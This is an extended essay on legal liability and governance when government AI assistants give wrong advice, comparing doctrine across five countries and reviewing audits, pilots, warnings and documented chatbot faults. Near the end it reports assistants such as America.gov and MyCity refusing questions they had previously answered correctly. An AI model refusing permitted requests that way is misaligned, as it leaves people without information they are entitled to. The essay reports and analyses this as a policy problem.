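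As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a government chatbot's wrong answer. The recent rulings concern companies, and PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers making businesses pay for answers their chatbots invented. The nearest case against a government comes from New Zealand, where an automated system at the Ministry of Justice, which did not answer questions from the public, produced inaccurate criminal history reports. In NBR's *Appeal Court ruling a warning to Govt on AI use, lawyer says*, Nick Chapman, a partner at the law firm Simpson Grierson, says the Court of Appeal's ruling suggests people can challenge AI-driven government decisions in court.

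The beekeeper's lawyer would therefore have to argue from older cases about human officials, leaflets and form letters. The table gives the likely results, which are not settled law.

| Country | Can he escape the fine? | Can he recover the $2,000? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Unlikely, unless the agency chooses to waive it | No, if the agency is federal |
| United Kingdom | Quite possibly, if the answer was clear and he left out nothing relevant | Possibly, for negligence or on an ombudsman's recommendation |
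| Canada | Possibly, if a court treats the assistant as an official source | Possibly, but less easily than from a company |
| Australia | Unlikely, unless the agency chooses to waive it | Possibly, for negligence or under a discretionary scheme |
| Germany | Probably, if he had no reason to doubt the answer | Possibly, if officials were at fault |

### United States: the citizen takes the risk

Estoppel is a legal rule that stops a party from going back on a statement that another person relied on. It is common in disputes between private parties, but it almost never works against the US government.

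In 1945, farmers in Idaho applied for crop insurance from a government-owned insurer. They told its local agents that they were reseeding 400 of their 460 acres on land already sown with winter wheat, and the agents said the whole crop was insurable. Drought destroyed most of it, and the insurer refused to pay because a regulation excluded reseeded wheat. In *Federal Crop Ins. Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), a U.S. Supreme Court majority assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay, but it ruled against the farmers. The government had published the regulation in the Federal Register, its official journal of rules, and the law treats everyone as knowing its contents. Justice Robert Jackson dissented, writing that a farmer who tried to read the Register "would never get time to plant any crops".

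The beekeeper is in much the same position. If the permit rule is in a published regulation, a court will presume he knew it, even though he asked the assistant because he didn't know it. A company could not defend itself this way. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* explains that when a business puts a chatbot in charge of customer service, what matters legally is what the business led customers to believe the chatbot could do, even if the chatbot had no actual authority to make promises.

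The U.S. Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) added a constitutional obstacle. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder who drove a school bus, asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. A specialist told him a rule that Congress had since changed and gave him an official form that had been correct in 1981. Richmond worked overtime, earned too much and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993. An assistant that retrieved an outdated leaflet would mislead people in the same way.

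The Court held that the Treasury can pay out money only as Congress has authorised, so wrong advice could not entitle Richmond to a benefit that the statute denied him. Otherwise, officials who disliked a limit on benefits could get around it by telling people that it did not apply.

The beekeeper has a somewhat better argument than Richmond, because canceling a fine does not pay out money that Congress has refused to spend. The Court left open whether estoppel could ever succeed in a case without a payment from the Treasury. Justice Byron White added that stopping the government from using a discretionary power is very different from ordering it to break a statute. Agencies often have discretion over fines. Still, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Civil Resource Manual*, now archived, no Supreme Court decision has ever used estoppel to hold the government to a statement, and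 the rule against estoppel applies whether or not the Treasury would lose money.

The Court has declined to close the door completely. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984), a health care provider had asked a government contractor whether it could claim certain wages from Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people. The contractor said yes, and the government later demanded $71,480 back. Government lawyers asked for a flat ban on estoppel. The Court refused, citing citizens' interest in "some minimum standard of decency, honor, and reliability" from their government. But it held that a claimant must prove at least what a private litigant would have to prove:

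1. The other side made a definite misrepresentation and had reason to expect the claimant to rely on it.
2. The claimant relied on it reasonably, and neither knew nor should have known that it was wrong.
3. The claimant ended up worse off as a result.

The provider lost because it was only returning money it should never have received, and because it had relied on oral advice from a contractor with no authority over policy.

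The beekeeper can show a definite statement and a real loss, so the argument would be about whether he reasonably relied on the statement. The Court preferred written advice because writing makes an author reflect and lets other people review the result. A judge could reasonably compare a chatbot's answer to a letter, because it is in writing and the beekeeper can keep it, or to a phone call, because no official reflected on it or reviewed it.

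He would be in a stronger position if the government prosecuted him. The Court noted that in a 1973 case it had let a company defend itself by arguing that the government had led it to believe its conduct was legal. Justice William Rehnquist thought that decision rested on fair warning rather than estoppel, but either ground helps a defendant.

A lawsuit could not recover the $2,000. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the federal government for many wrongs its employees commit, but it excludes claims for misrepresentation, whether careless or deliberate. Congress can still help individuals, and it once passed a private law for servicemen who had joined the wrong retirement plan after bad advice. It can also protect people by statute, as it did in 1989 for those who failed to apply for Social Security because of misinformation. The law treats them as having applied on the date they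 received the misinformation. However, it covers misinformation from an "officer or employee" of the agency, and a court might decide that a chatbot is neither.

State law governs claims against a city such as New York, and it gives little more protection to people who rely on officials' mistakes. In 1988 New York's highest court allowed the city to revoke part of a building permit that its officials had issued by mistake. The developer had already built to the height the permit allowed and later had to take down twelve storeys.

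Federal tax law offers limited relief from penalties to people who follow the Interactive Tax Assistant. The IRS must cancel a penalty caused by an employee's wrong written advice if the taxpayer asked for the advice in writing and gave accurate information. But the tool carries a disclaimer that its answers are not "written advice", as Blank and Osofsky (2023) point out in *Automated Agencies*. A taxpayer can also avoid some penalties by showing a "reasonable basis" for a claim, but that basis must rest on sources such as statutes, regulations and court decisions. The taxpayer can also plead good faith and reasonable cause, and the result depends on the circumstances.

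### Does simple guidance hurt people without lawyers?

Blank and Osofsky argue that these rules combine badly with the way agencies explain the law. They use "simplexity" to mean a clear and simple explanation of a complicated law that leaves out complications that still apply. For instance, when a user selected "artificial teeth" from a list of medical expenses, the Interactive Tax Assistant said the expense was deductible but left out conditions that the researchers found in the statute.

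People who can afford lawyers and accountants pay them to read the law itself. Everyone else tends to treat the official answer as the law, and an error in either direction can hurt them. If the answer is stricter than the law, a taxpayer gives up a deduction or an immigrant cancels a trip abroad, and nobody tells them they had a choice. If the answer is too generous, they may make a claim that the agency later rejects, and they can't use the answer to defend themselves. A wealthier person can get a lawyer's written opinion, which may protect against penalties even if the claim fails.

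All the officials Blank and Osofsky interviewed agreed that people could not legally rely on the tools. Some also thought people did not rely on them in practice, because the same information was already on the agency's website. But Emma, the immigration service's assistant, had by then answered more than 35 million enquiries, and the people asking were probably relying on the answers.

Blank and Osofsky propose to bind an agency to statements its tool makes to everyone in the same words. They would not bind it to answers that depend on facts a user has entered, because users could get the answer they wanted by leaving something out. People could still use either kind of answer as a defence against penalties if they had relied on it reasonably.

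The U.S. Supreme Court anticipated the main objection in 1990, when it reasoned that a government bound by everything its officials said would give less advice, and that people who could not afford private advice would suffer most. This is a serious objection to binding agencies, since an assistant is an optional service that a cautious agency can switch off. It has less force against the proposal on penalties, because the taxpayer would still pay the tax and the agency would lose only a penalty that it has little reason to impose on someone who followed its instructions.

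Another reply is that the alternatives to automated guidance are poor. In 2021 the IRS answered only 11% of the calls it received, and its printed guides can run to hundreds of pages. Blank and Osofsky accept this and do not claim that automated guidance is uniquely bad, but they are concerned that officials seem unaware of what the public loses in exchange for speed.

Another question is whether agencies should have to consult the public before a tool gives its interpretation of the law, as they must before making binding rules. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the two researchers are probably right that the Interactive Tax Assistant only interprets the law, so the consultation requirement does not apply. That leaves the public few ways to object to an answer before people start acting on it.

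The evidence is also getting old, since the research ran from 2019 through 2023 (Blank and Osofsky, 2025, *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance*). The tools were scripted, as Lawsky explains in *The Automated Legal Guidance Effect*. A language model seldom gives two people identical words, so a promise to stand by uniform statements would cover almost nothing it writes. The proposed defence against penalties would apply more easily to a language model, because it depends only on whether a person acted reasonably on the answer they received.

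### United Kingdom: a clear answer to a full question

British courts rarely apply estoppel to public bodies. They instead use legitimate expectation, a public-law doctrine that can hold an authority to a clear promise or settled practice. Under the standard Lord Justice Bingham set in a tax case reported in 1990, the statement must be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification", and the person must have told the authority everything relevant.

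"You do not need a permit" is clear, but the agency's lawyers would look at the rest of the conversation. If the beekeeper didn't mention that the honey was going to a country with special rules, he asked an incomplete question. If the reply ended with "check the export page before you ship", the lawyers would call that a relevant qualification.

A court may let an authority break even a clear promise if the public interest is strong enough, and it generally won't order an authority to do something that a statute forbids. The beekeeper therefore can't use the answer as a substitute for a permit, but he can argue that it is unfair to fine him for exports he made before anyone corrected the mistake. The doctrine still has some force against central government. Maggs and Talbot report in *R (HI) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* that in December 2025 the Court of Appeal refused the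 Home Secretary permission to appeal in an immigration case about such an expectation.

If the agency prosecuted him, a 1997 case would help his defence. Planning officers at Brent council in London told a company that it did not need consent for some temporary advertising hoardings. The council then prosecuted the company for putting them up without consent, and the High Court held that the prosecution was an abuse of process.

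To recover the $2,000, the beekeeper would need to prove negligent misstatement. A public body can be liable if it took responsibility to him for the accuracy of a statement, made the statement carelessly, and caused him a loss because he reasonably relied on the statement. In 1996 the Court of Appeal held a council in Cornwall liable after a food safety inspector made the owners of a guest house carry out expensive building work that the law did not require. That inspector was dealing with one business and threatening to close it. A leaflet written for everybody would rarely create the same responsibility. An assistant's answer falls between the two, because it responds to one person's question but no official is aware of that person.

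An ombudsman is probably the more realistic route for losses this small. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman investigates complaints about government departments, and wrong or misleading advice can count as maladministration. Complaining is free and does not require proof of a legal duty. The ombudsman can recommend an apology and compensation but can't force a department to pay.

### Canada: why the Air Canada case does not settle it

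The best-known chatbot ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. On the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a passenger could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights, applied in time and received no refund.

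Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated this as negligent misrepresentation, the Canadian name for much the same claim as negligent misstatement. He went through its elements in turn:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer.
2. The chatbot's statement was misleading, as an employee had admitted by email.
3. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate.
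4. Moffatt's reliance was reasonable, since customers should not have to check one part of a website against another.
5. Moffatt lost money by booking last-minute flights at full fare.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, "including a chatbot". Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between the full fares and the reduced ones. With interest and fees, the airline owed $812.02.

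A ministry would find it just as hard to win by arguing that its chatbot is a separate entity. The rest of the decision is much less useful to the beekeeper. A small-claims tribunal does not set precedents for the courts, and Hedley (2024), in an email to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also defended itself badly, relying on contract terms it did not produce and giving no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been.

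The more important difference is the duty of care, which Rivers based on a commercial relationship. A ministry that answers questions about permits isn't selling anything. In 2011 the Supreme Court of Canada held that the federal government did not owe smokers a duty of care for telling the general public that low-tar cigarettes were less harmful, because it had no specific dealings with the smokers. The beekeeper had something like a specific dealing, since he asked a question and got a reply. A Canadian court would have to decide whether a conversation with software counts.

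The beekeeper may have more success contesting the fine. Canadian courts recognise a defence called officially induced error, which the Supreme Court set out for regulatory offences in 2006. The defendant must show that he considered whether his conduct was legal, obtained advice from an appropriate official, and relied on advice that was reasonable but wrong. If he succeeds, the court stays the prosecution. The beekeeper meets these conditions well, except that software is not obviously an "official". He would argue that the agency chose the assistant to give advice on its behalf. The defence also developed in prosecutions, so it may not apply to a fine that an agency imposes without going to court.

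### Australia: was there a decision at all?

Australian courts have already considered an official statement written by software. A taxpayer named Pintarich owed about $822,000 in tax and $344,000 in interest, and had asked the tax office to cancel the interest. In December 2014 he received a letter accepting a lump sum of $839,115.43, which supposedly included the interest. If it did, the office had agreed to take about $17,000 of the interest and give up the other $327,000.

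The tax office later said it had never made that decision. According to Accountants Daily, an officer had issued the letter from a bulk-mail template that did not let him change the text or the interest calculation. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges sided with the office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, a test that AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) traces to an earlier immigration case. Because no official had reached the conclusion expressed in the letter, the office could still charge the interest.

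The third judge, Duncan Kerr, found for the taxpayer. He thought the law had to recognise that agencies now make decisions without a person thinking through each one. In October 2018 Australia's highest court, the High Court, refused to hear an appeal because it saw too little chance of success. The Tax Institute (2018), a professional body, published a comment calling the legal debate over what counts as a decision "practically of no help" in running a modern tax system. Pintarich had used the letter in his own financial planning, and nothing in it suggested that its contents lacked an official's agreement.

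Under the majority's reasoning, the beekeeper would lose if he claimed that the agency had decided to exempt him, because a chatbot's reply involves even less human thought than a form letter. That reasoning would not prevent him from challenging the fine, which is itself a decision.

That challenge would probably fail too. A lobster fisherman in Western Australia asked the fisheries department for the regulations, and the department gave him a set that lacked the rule closing certain waters to him. He fished there, and in 2004 the High Court held that ignorance of the rule was no defence. An assistant whose search finds a rule but misses the exception could put someone in the same position.

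The beekeeper could still sue for negligence. In 1981 the High Court held a council liable for failing to tell a company about a road-widening plan that affected land the company was buying. National agencies can also pay compensation for "defective administration", which includes giving incorrect or ambiguous advice. Under this scheme he would not have to prove that the agency was legally liable, but he would have no right to the money.

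### Germany: liability for wrong information

German law starts from a more generous rule. Under section 839 of the Civil Code and Article 34 of the constitution, the state must compensate a person when someone exercising a public office carelessly breaches a duty owed to that person. The courts have long held that information given by officials must be correct, clear and complete. The state can be liable even if the official made no promise and the citizen bought nothing.

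The beekeeper would struggle to prove fault, because he would have to show that a person was careless, and no official wrote the reply. He could blame the people who released the assistant without enough testing or left it running after complaints, but he would need the agency's records to prove it. His claim would also fail if he should have doubted the answer, or if he could have prevented the loss by challenging the agency's action in time.

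In 1986 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held a public authority liable for traffic lights that had shown green in two directions at once. It applied a North Rhine-Westphalia state law that did not require fault. The ruling may not extend to government assistants, because it depended on one state's law and because a green light is an official instruction, while a chatbot's answer is only information.

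The fine is easier to contest, because a person who unknowingly breaks an administrative rule commits no punishable offence if the mistake was unavoidable. Someone who asked the competent authority and got a clear answer can usually show this, though no court seems to have applied this defence to a chatbot's answer.

A German ruling against Google may also influence how courts treat chatbots. In June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held the company liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The software had linked two publishers to scams, although none of its cited sources did. Heaton (2026) reports in *You can't blame the AI* that the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. Google intends to challenge the judgment, according to TechCentral's *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (2026). The case supports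 holding an operator responsible for what its model writes. However, it protected businesses that were the subject of false statements, while the beekeeper's complaint is that he believed what he read.

### What a disclaimer does

A disclaimer affects a legal claim mainly by changing what the reader could reasonably believe. In an American estoppel claim, it makes reliance look careless. In a British claim based on legitimate expectation, it can count as qualifying the promise. It can also defeat a claim for negligent misstatement. In the 1963 case that established this kind of claim in English law, a bank had given a careless reference for a customer but headed it "without responsibility". The House of Lords held that those words defeated the claim.

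Parliament later limited such disclaimers. A court can now disregard one that is unreasonable or unfair, whether it comes from a business, a government department or a council. In 1989 the House of Lords refused to let a council in Worcestershire rely on a disclaimer after its surveyor had carelessly valued a house. The buyers had modest means and little practical choice but to depend on the valuation. People who use a government assistant because they can't afford a lawyer could make a similar argument.

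In the Munich case, Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. According to Heaton, the court rejected this argument because a confident and complete answer is a statement in its own right, even if a careful reader could disprove it. Rivers took a similar view of the link in the Air Canada chatbot's reply.

Tribunals have less sympathy for people who rely on a chatbot unconnected to the office concerned. Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address* describes an Australian company that wanted to contest the seizure of $80,000 worth of fireworks. The company asked ChatGPT where to send its application and, the day before the deadline, emailed it to the address ChatGPT gave, which did not exist. Commissioner Julian Arndt refused to give the company more time and said the case demonstrated the risk of relying on a chatbot without verification.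 The company could have found the address on the official website. It is less clear where else a person should check after asking the government's own assistant, because that person has already gone to the official website.

The wording and position of the warning should therefore matter a great deal. A general notice that AI can make mistakes doesn't help the beekeeper work out which answers to doubt. If the reply itself included a sentence such as "Some countries require a permit, so check this list before you ship", he would know what to check and could avoid the loss. A notice also works less well when the service contradicts it, as MyCity did.

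Many of the scripted tools that Blank and Osofsky studied had weaker warnings or none. One official insisted that the agency's answers were not binding but conceded that no general disclaimer told users so. Blank and Osofsky want agencies to state plainly how far people can rely on an answer. That would be more honest, but the beekeeper would be no better protected if he had nobody else to ask.

### Proving what the assistant wrote

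All of these claims depend on the beekeeper being able to prove what the assistant told him. Moffatt had a screenshot, and Air Canada did not dispute it. Without the screenshot, the tribunal would have had to decide whether to believe his memory of the conversation if the airline denied it.

Disputes over spoken promises show how difficult that can be. *Cross-examination in judicial review*, by Streeten and Feeney, describes a 2025 case in which a parish council said that a local leader had made a binding promise at a meeting about the route of a path. Five witnesses gave oral evidence, but the High Court rejected the claim. The beekeeper was alone with his phone, so he is the only witness.

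A person can't recreate an assistant's answer by asking again, because replies vary and the agency may have changed the assistant since then. For a scripted chatbot, a dated archive of the stored answers would show which answers it could have given on a given day, but none of the agencies that Blank and Osofsky interviewed gave the public one. For a generative assistant, even a complete archive of official pages would not be enough, because the error may be in a sentence that never appeared on any of them.

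The agency may have the only complete record of a conversation and may not keep it for long. Under a retention limit such as MyCity's 30 days, the record could easily be gone before a fine arrived. When a party withholds relevant evidence without a good explanation, a court may infer that the evidence would have hurt its case, as Rivers did when Air Canada gave no figure for its reduced fare. But an agency that deleted a conversation under a published privacy policy has a good explanation for not producing it.

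The beekeeper needs a dated record of the whole conversation, including his own questions, because the agency will argue that he left something out. A screenshot of one sentence can't disprove that, and the agency may suggest that he edited it. Blank and Osofsky recommend letting users download everything they entered and everything the tool replied. They suggest that users might have to give a name and date of birth to get this record, which would deter some people from asking about debts or immigration status. An agency could avoid that by printing a random reference number on each transcript and keeping a copy under the same number. The beekeeper could then prove what the assistant wrote without having identified himself when he asked.

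## Which rules and institutions changed what assistants did?

A court deals with a wrong answer only after someone has acted on it. Governments have also tried to prevent wrong answers, with rules and with practices such as pilots, audits and expert review. Most of the rules cover decisions but not advice. When assistants changed, it was usually because a reporter, a user, an auditor or the operator's own staff had found a fault.

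### Rules written for decisions

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to publish an assessment of a covered system's likely impact and test the system for unintended bias before putting it into use. Unless the impact is at the lowest of four levels, qualified experts must also review the system, and the department must publish at least a summary of their findings. Once the system is in use, the department must monitor the results, tell people how to challenge them and publish information on how well the system works.

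These conditions would suit an assistant well, but the directive covers only systems used to make "an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client". An administrative decision is one that an official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action, but not one that directs a client to government websites.

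Canada's AI Answers writes an answer and adds a link, so it does more than direct people to websites. It is probably still outside the directive, since no official uses its answers to make decisions. Suppose a program wrongly states that seasonal workers cannot claim a benefit. The directive covers this if an official reads the statement while assessing a claim, but not if a worker reads it at home, even though the official has training and might notice the error. The worker may not apply for the benefit, and then there is no decision to appeal.

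The guide suggests that departments consider following the directive voluntarily for systems it does not cover. The tax agency is exempt because of the law that created it, so the directive would not have applied to Charlie even if it had covered advice.

The US budget office makes a similar distinction. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, by its director, Vought (2025), orders agencies to take precautions with "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as civil rights, health or access to government services. Agencies must test such a system before release, have someone outside the development team review an impact assessment, monitor the system in use and offer people a human review where appropriate. They must stop using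 any system that does not comply. They had to document all this by 3 April 2026, about six months before America.gov opened.

An assistant that only answers questions is probably not high-impact, because the memorandum's list of uses presumed to be high-impact refers to "an agency decision or action". If a retiree misses a Medicare deadline because America.gov gave the wrong date, the definition might seem to apply, since the answer was the main basis for a decision to wait that had a significant effect. However, the retiree made that decision, not the agency.

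That may change in 2027, when America.gov is due to handle applications, because the list includes the "ability to apply for" critical federal services and benefits. The application form would then need all the precautions, but they might still not be required for an answer that wrongly persuades someone not to fill in the form.

### Rules that do cover advice

One US rule on political neutrality applies to advice as well as decisions. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires any language model that an agency buys to be truthful when people ask for facts and to be nonpartisan, however the agency uses it. New contracts must include both principles, and an agency can end a contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. The Department of Energy (2026) applied the rule to its own purchasing in a May 2026 letter. The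 rule expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

Enforcement by contract works only if the supplier is at fault. If America.gov refused election questions because Gemini or Grok was too restrictive, the government could demand a correction from Google or SpaceXAI. If someone on the government's side instructed the assistant to refuse, the supplier has done nothing wrong, and the memorandum contains no procedure for complaining about the agency. It is also unclear whether a refusal breaks the rule on truthfulness, because it states nothing false.

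The memorandum does list the right evidence. Agencies may ask a supplier for its system-level prompts, the types of output its filters restrict, and the results of tests that compare paired questions on political topics. The same records from its operator would probably settle much of the argument about America.gov's refusals.

ACUS wrote its 2022 recommendation specifically for automated advice, and it addresses problems that the decision rules ignore. It advises federal agencies to:

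- put users in touch with a person if the tool fails to answer or proves hard to use;
- correct errors promptly and show the date of the last update;
- keep a searchable public archive that identifies and explains each update;
- give users a written record of the conversation, with the date and time;
- consider whether relying on the tool in good faith should protect a person from penalties, and announce the answer prominently.

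Such an archive for America.gov could show whether anyone changed the assistant on 29 September. But the recommendation is only advice to agencies. It also refers to updates of a tool's "content", which an agency could take to mean its pages and scripts but not its system prompt.

The United Kingdom relies more on disclosure. Its algorithmic transparency standard covers tools that deal directly with the public and tools that influence decisions. Publishing a record does not make a tool's answers correct, and GOV.UK Chat still misjudged the heating-payment question months after its record appeared. But the record does help critics ask better questions, such as why the published description of the assistant's final check leaves out groundedness.

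The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) explains that, from 2 August 2026, organisations that provide chatbots in the European Union must design them to tell users that they are talking to a machine. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) points out that the disclosure duty took effect on time and applies whatever a system's level of risk. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to meet a separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content.

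The guidelines were slower to take effect than the duty. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) states that they apply only once the Commission has formally adopted them in every official language.

This duty would probably not have prevented any of the failures described so far. People who asked MyCity about tips, for example, already knew they were using a chatbot.

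### Pilots need a limit and a pass mark

GOV.UK Chat spent more than two and a half years in prototypes and limited trials before every user of the GOV.UK app could try it. New York also called MyCity a pilot, but it opened the chatbot to the public on the first day and never set a date for deciding whether it worked, so the label did not limit the damage.

Vought's April memorandum exempts pilots from the precautions for high-impact AI if they are limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and people can opt in and out where possible. Those conditions would have excluded something like MyCity, which was in beta for over two years. The Government of Canada applies its directive to any pilot whose outputs contribute to decisions about real clients. This stricter rule seems better, because a person can lose a benefit in a pilot as easily as in a finished service.

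A pilot must also be large enough to show rare faults. A fault affecting one answer in 1,000 would have had about a 93% chance of appearing at least once among the 2,670 questions in GOV.UK Chat's app test, but about a 9% chance among the Alaska court's 91 test questions. Small tests are good at finding only common errors, such as the false legal principles that the court's staff caught.

Test results matter only if someone is willing to act on them. The official in charge of Mitoyo's rubbish assistant wanted accuracy close to 100% and would not launch at 90%. New York's officials never published a minimum accuracy for keeping MyCity open, so no test result could have forced them to close it.

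### Who reads the answers?

A fault in a pilot is useful only if someone recognises it. In the last of Canada's three AI Answers trials, reviewers graded about 36% of the answers. If they chose at random, they had a 36% chance of seeing a fault that occurred once and about an 89% chance of seeing one that occurred five times. A service with hundreds of thousands of questions couldn't afford to grade a third of its answers, but it can grade a much smaller share and still see the common faults.

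Operators may also miss faults in their own work, as New York's technology office did. To address this, the US memorandum requires a reviewer who did not help develop the system, although that reviewer works for the same agency.

Reviewers also find only the problems they look for. Parallel Parliament reproduces a minister's statement that the GOV.UK Chat team had worked with the AI Security Institute, a government research body, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot's language model, to build guardrails against malicious or inappropriate use. The team also had people attack the system to find weaknesses. The safeguards held, but a few months later tax specialists got wrong answers to ordinary questions. An assistant needs testers who know the benefit rules at least as much as it needs testers who know how to break software.

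Someone must also be responsible for correcting what the testers find. Canada's directive makes a senior official responsible for each system it covers, and the US memorandum requires a signature from the person who accepts the risk. Neither rule makes anyone responsible for a particular answer. MyCity's false answer about tips, for example, drew on a page that correctly stated a rule about reporting them, and the people who maintained that page could fairly have said it contained no mistake. An office would have had to take responsibility for MyCity's answer to "May I take my workers' tips?" as well as for its own page.

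In Mitoyo, a single division was responsible for both the information and the corrections, which made responsibility clear but wore out the staff.

Auditors can read internal records that reporters never see, which is how New York's auditors found the flaw in the city's accuracy figure. Testing from outside would not have shown it. But audits are slow, and Charlie had been answering the public for about five years when the federal auditors tested it. Auditors also usually cannot force a change. New York's technology office rejected its auditors' recommendation of structured testing. McDonough (2026), in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, reports that the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, found the city had only partially carried out 2023 recommendations on government AI.

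### When a member of staff can help

Handing users over to an official is useful when the assistant refuses to answer, but much less so when it gives a confident wrong answer, because users then have no reason to ask anyone else.

In October 2026 New York proposed a rule that would require companies to tell customers when customer service is automated and to let them speak to a person, according to *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026). Companies' automated systems would also have to avoid giving irrelevant or incorrect information. MyCity's answers, as reported in the first week of press coverage, would have broken that last requirement. If the city builds another assistant, it could reasonably hold itself to the same standard.

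### What happened after someone found a fault?

The table lists the documented cases in which someone found a fault, including faults that operators found privately. The times run from the first known report or test to the first known change.

| Assistant | Who found the fault | Time until something changed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MyCity, New York | Reporters | Four days for a stronger warning, about a week for some answers, 22 months for closure | Some answers corrected, scope later narrowed, service closed |
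| America.gov | Reporters | Hours | Refusals replaced some answers, many of which returned the next day; cause unproved |
| Ask Jamie, Singapore health ministry | A user | Soon afterwards | Service switched off |
| Berufsinfomat, Austria | Users | Not recorded | Efforts to correct the output, with no published result |
| SARAH, World Health Organization | Reporters and a radiologist | No change on record | Nothing known |
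| Dai-chan, Osaka | A user, then the press | No change on record | Nothing known |
| RealFood.gov | Reporters | Soon after they sent questions | "Grok" became "AI" on the page, but the link stayed |
| Ask CAL FIRE | Reporters and the agency's staff | Up to six weeks for one answer | That answer corrected |
| Charlie, Canada | Federal auditors | Weeks after the audit | System replaced, as the agency had already planned |
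| Rubbish assistant, Mitoyo | City staff | Five weeks | Public trial ended |
| AVA, Alaska | Court staff | Before release | Source material vetted, launch delayed |
| GOV.UK Chat | Its own team | Between trials | Model, search, prompts and checks changed |
| AI Answers, Canada | Its own team | By the second trial | New method for answering in French |

Outsiders found the fault in nine of the thirteen cases, with help from staff in one. Their discoveries often led to quick changes, but sometimes only to the text around the assistant. For example, New York rewrote its warning and RealFood.gov removed a brand name.

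The four operators that found their assistants' faults on their own all changed the assistant itself or kept it from the public. They had time, because nobody was waiting for a statement by the end of the day, and they had the full set of questions and answers, whereas a reporter usually has some screenshots.

How quickly an operator responds to a failure is a poor guide to how well it responds. America.gov changed within hours, but for a while it was less useful because it had stopped answering questions that it used to answer correctly. MyCity also moved from giving false answers towards wrongly refusing to answer, though much more slowly. An operator under pressure from the press has a strong incentive to prevent another embarrassing screenshot, and refusing does that as well as answering correctly, with less work.

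The cases also show that the power to withdraw an assistant does little good without agreement on what justifies using it. Singapore's health ministry switched off Ask Jamie over obviously wrong answers, while Mayor Adams kept MyCity online despite more dangerous answers.

### Do warnings change what people do?

New York first responded by strengthening its warning, which is probably the cheapest response available to any operator. The GOV.UK Chat team has studied warnings in more detail. *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes three mistaken beliefs among the chatbot's users. Some thought an answer could be wrong only if they had asked the question badly, some thought answers could not be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK, and others thought they would spot any mistake themselves.

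People's belief that they can spot mistakes is especially worrying because a warning may not change it. A person can accept that the assistant makes errors and still act on one, confident that any error would be obvious.

The team's first two designs, a short notice on the start page and a separate warning page before the chat, did not work well enough. The team then moved the warning into the chat as a series of messages, timed so people could read each one before the next appeared. The messages explained what a hallucination is and that false information can sound confident. At the end, users had to choose between "I understand" and "tell me more".

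The designers also changed the assistant's appearance. Their tests had shown that GOV.UK's crown logo made people trust the tool. They gave the assistant an avatar, an emoji and the label "experimental" so that it would look different from the rest of the site.

After these changes, just under 80% of research participants understood that the assistant could give inaccurate information. About one in five still did not, although the team had redesigned the warning twice. The team describes the result as a lot higher than in earlier tests, but it had asked the question slightly differently then, so the wording may account for some of the rise. It published neither the earlier figure nor the number of participants.

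Users may also understand a warning without acting on it. The assistant links to the source pages for each answer so that people can check it, and the team saw users follow the links when they wanted more detail or reassurance. But the team also found that users saw the links as a sign of credibility, so even an unopened link could make them trust an answer more.

Researchers could test whether a warning changes what people do by giving volunteers invented tax problems and an assistant that gets some of them wrong. Some volunteers, chosen at random, would see a warning, and the researchers would count how often each group acted on the right answers and on the wrong ones. Neither New York nor the GOV.UK Chat team has published such a comparison.

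The number of right answers people act on and the number of wrong ones both matter. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right. Suppose also that people act on 90% of answers without a warning and 70% with a general warning, whether or not the answer is right.

| | Act on a right answer | Act on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 810 | 90 |
| General warning | 630 | 70 |

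The warning prevents 20 mistakes, but 180 other people hesitate over a correct answer. That is worthwhile if they only spend two minutes reading the linked page, but it may not be if they give up a claim or join the queue for a helpline. A warning shown only on doubtful answers would work better, if the assistant could identify them.

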